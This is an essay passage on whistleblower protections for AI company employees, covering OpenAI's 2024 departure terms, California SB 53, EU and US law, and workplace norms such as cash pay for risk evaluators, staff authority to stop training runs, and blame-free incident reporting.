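In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said his shares were worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, but a threat like this can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

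The following month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism of risks, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization. They also asked companies to support open criticism, and not to punish employees who go public after other routes have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers of AI are legal.

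California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly addresses this complaint. It protects an employee who reasonably believes that a frontier developer's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report problems internally.

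However, this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Many of the employees who exposed corporate fraud simply came across it at work, and an engineer who found a dangerous result that way would have to rely on weaker general laws. The employee must also report to the right people, such as the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Private evaluators like METR aren't on the list, which could matter in disputes like Tomek Korbak's with OpenAI.

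SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. Its fines reach $1 million per violation, so even a 30 percent share would bring a whistleblower at most $300,000 per violation, far less than many employees hold in stock.

The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees. If a company punishes someone who has made a report, it has to prove that it had another reason. But the directive protects reports of breaches, so it gives little protection to people who report dangers that the AI Act allows.

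The United States has no equivalent federal law. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill, would protect people who warn Congress, the Justice Department or their boss about a security hole or a safety failure. An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back and double the pay she had missed, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups backed the bill. It had been in committee since May 2025 and was still there in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

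Double back pay may not fully compensate an employee dismissed from an AI company. If she earned $300,000 a year and won her case after two years, she would receive $1.2 million. If she had also lost $10 million in unvested shares, she would still be far worse off unless the court restored them.

### Norms for AI work

The law protects people who object, and companies can also arrange the work so that objecting is easier or less often necessary. Several proposals would do this, each by correcting a different problem.

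Companies should pay risk evaluators in cash rather than shares. An employee who decides whether a model is safe to release usually owns shares that would lose value if she said no. If she has $10 million in shares and a delay would cut their price by 5 percent, saying no would cost her $500,000. Paying her in cash removes that cost. The change is fairly cheap, because a company that pays 50 evaluators $600,000 each in cash spends $30 million a year but keeps the shares it would have given them.

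Evaluators paid in cash instead of shares would give up the chance of a fortune, though, and the best of them might move to teams that still offer it. They would also still depend on the company for their jobs. Some people object that an evaluator with shares is more convincing when she raises the alarm, because doing so costs her money, and that colleagues will trust her more if she is paid as they are. This objection is reasonable if the main danger is that managers ignore warnings. But owning shares may discourage evaluators from giving warnings at all, so cash pay seems better on balance. It should also cover the executives who make the final decision, although they are the least likely to accept it.

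**Companies should give staff the authority to stop a run.** An engineer who sees something alarming during training or testing may have to persuade several managers before anyone acts. If she can stop the run herself, action doesn't depend on her warning reaching senior managers. Mistaken stops would be expensive. If 100 people had this authority and each wrongly stopped a run once every two years, at $1 million each time, the company would lose $50 million a year. That would be worth paying to remove a 1 percent yearly chance of a $10 billion accident.

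It is more likely that nobody will use the authority to stop work. People can see the losses from a mistaken stop and who caused them, but not the disaster that a justified stop prevented. Managers can also persuade a worried engineer to back down within the hour, much as Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation against launching Challenger the night before the launch. A company could prevent such a quick reversal by requiring somebody outside the project to approve the restart.

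Naming one person as responsible for each release is a remedy for the problem of many hands. That person can expect most of the blame, so they have a reason to ask what the others know. Licensed engineers already accept this responsibility when they stamp a drawing. The drawback is excessive caution, because someone who takes the blame for a bad release but gets little credit for a good one will also block some releases that would do more good than harm.

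The company might also name someone too junior to refuse, who would then serve mainly as a scapegoat. The person named should therefore have the power to say no. Even then, she can't pay for a $100 billion accident, so this norm is better for making someone gather information than for making her pay.

AI agents should have restricted access by default, because some developers bear little of the loss when an agent causes harm and stop reading permission requests. These developers will find the restriction somewhat inconvenient and ask for exceptions. Each exception may be harmless, but if 1 percent of the developers who still have the restriction get a permanent exception each week, about 40 percent will have one within a year. Exceptions should therefore expire unless someone renews them.

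**Blame-free incident reporting.** Shared incident reports correct mistaken beliefs about *p*. If five companies each have two near misses a year and share them, each can learn from ten. Staff will report their own mistakes only if they don't expect punishment. But a promise not to punish mistakes also slightly weakens the incentive to be careful, and it conflicts with holding a named person responsible.

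Aviation has found a workable compromise. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, but this doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, collects the reports and removes the names. Anonymizing reports would be harder for AI companies, because there are so few of them that readers, including lawyers for anyone hurt, could often guess which one had the accident.
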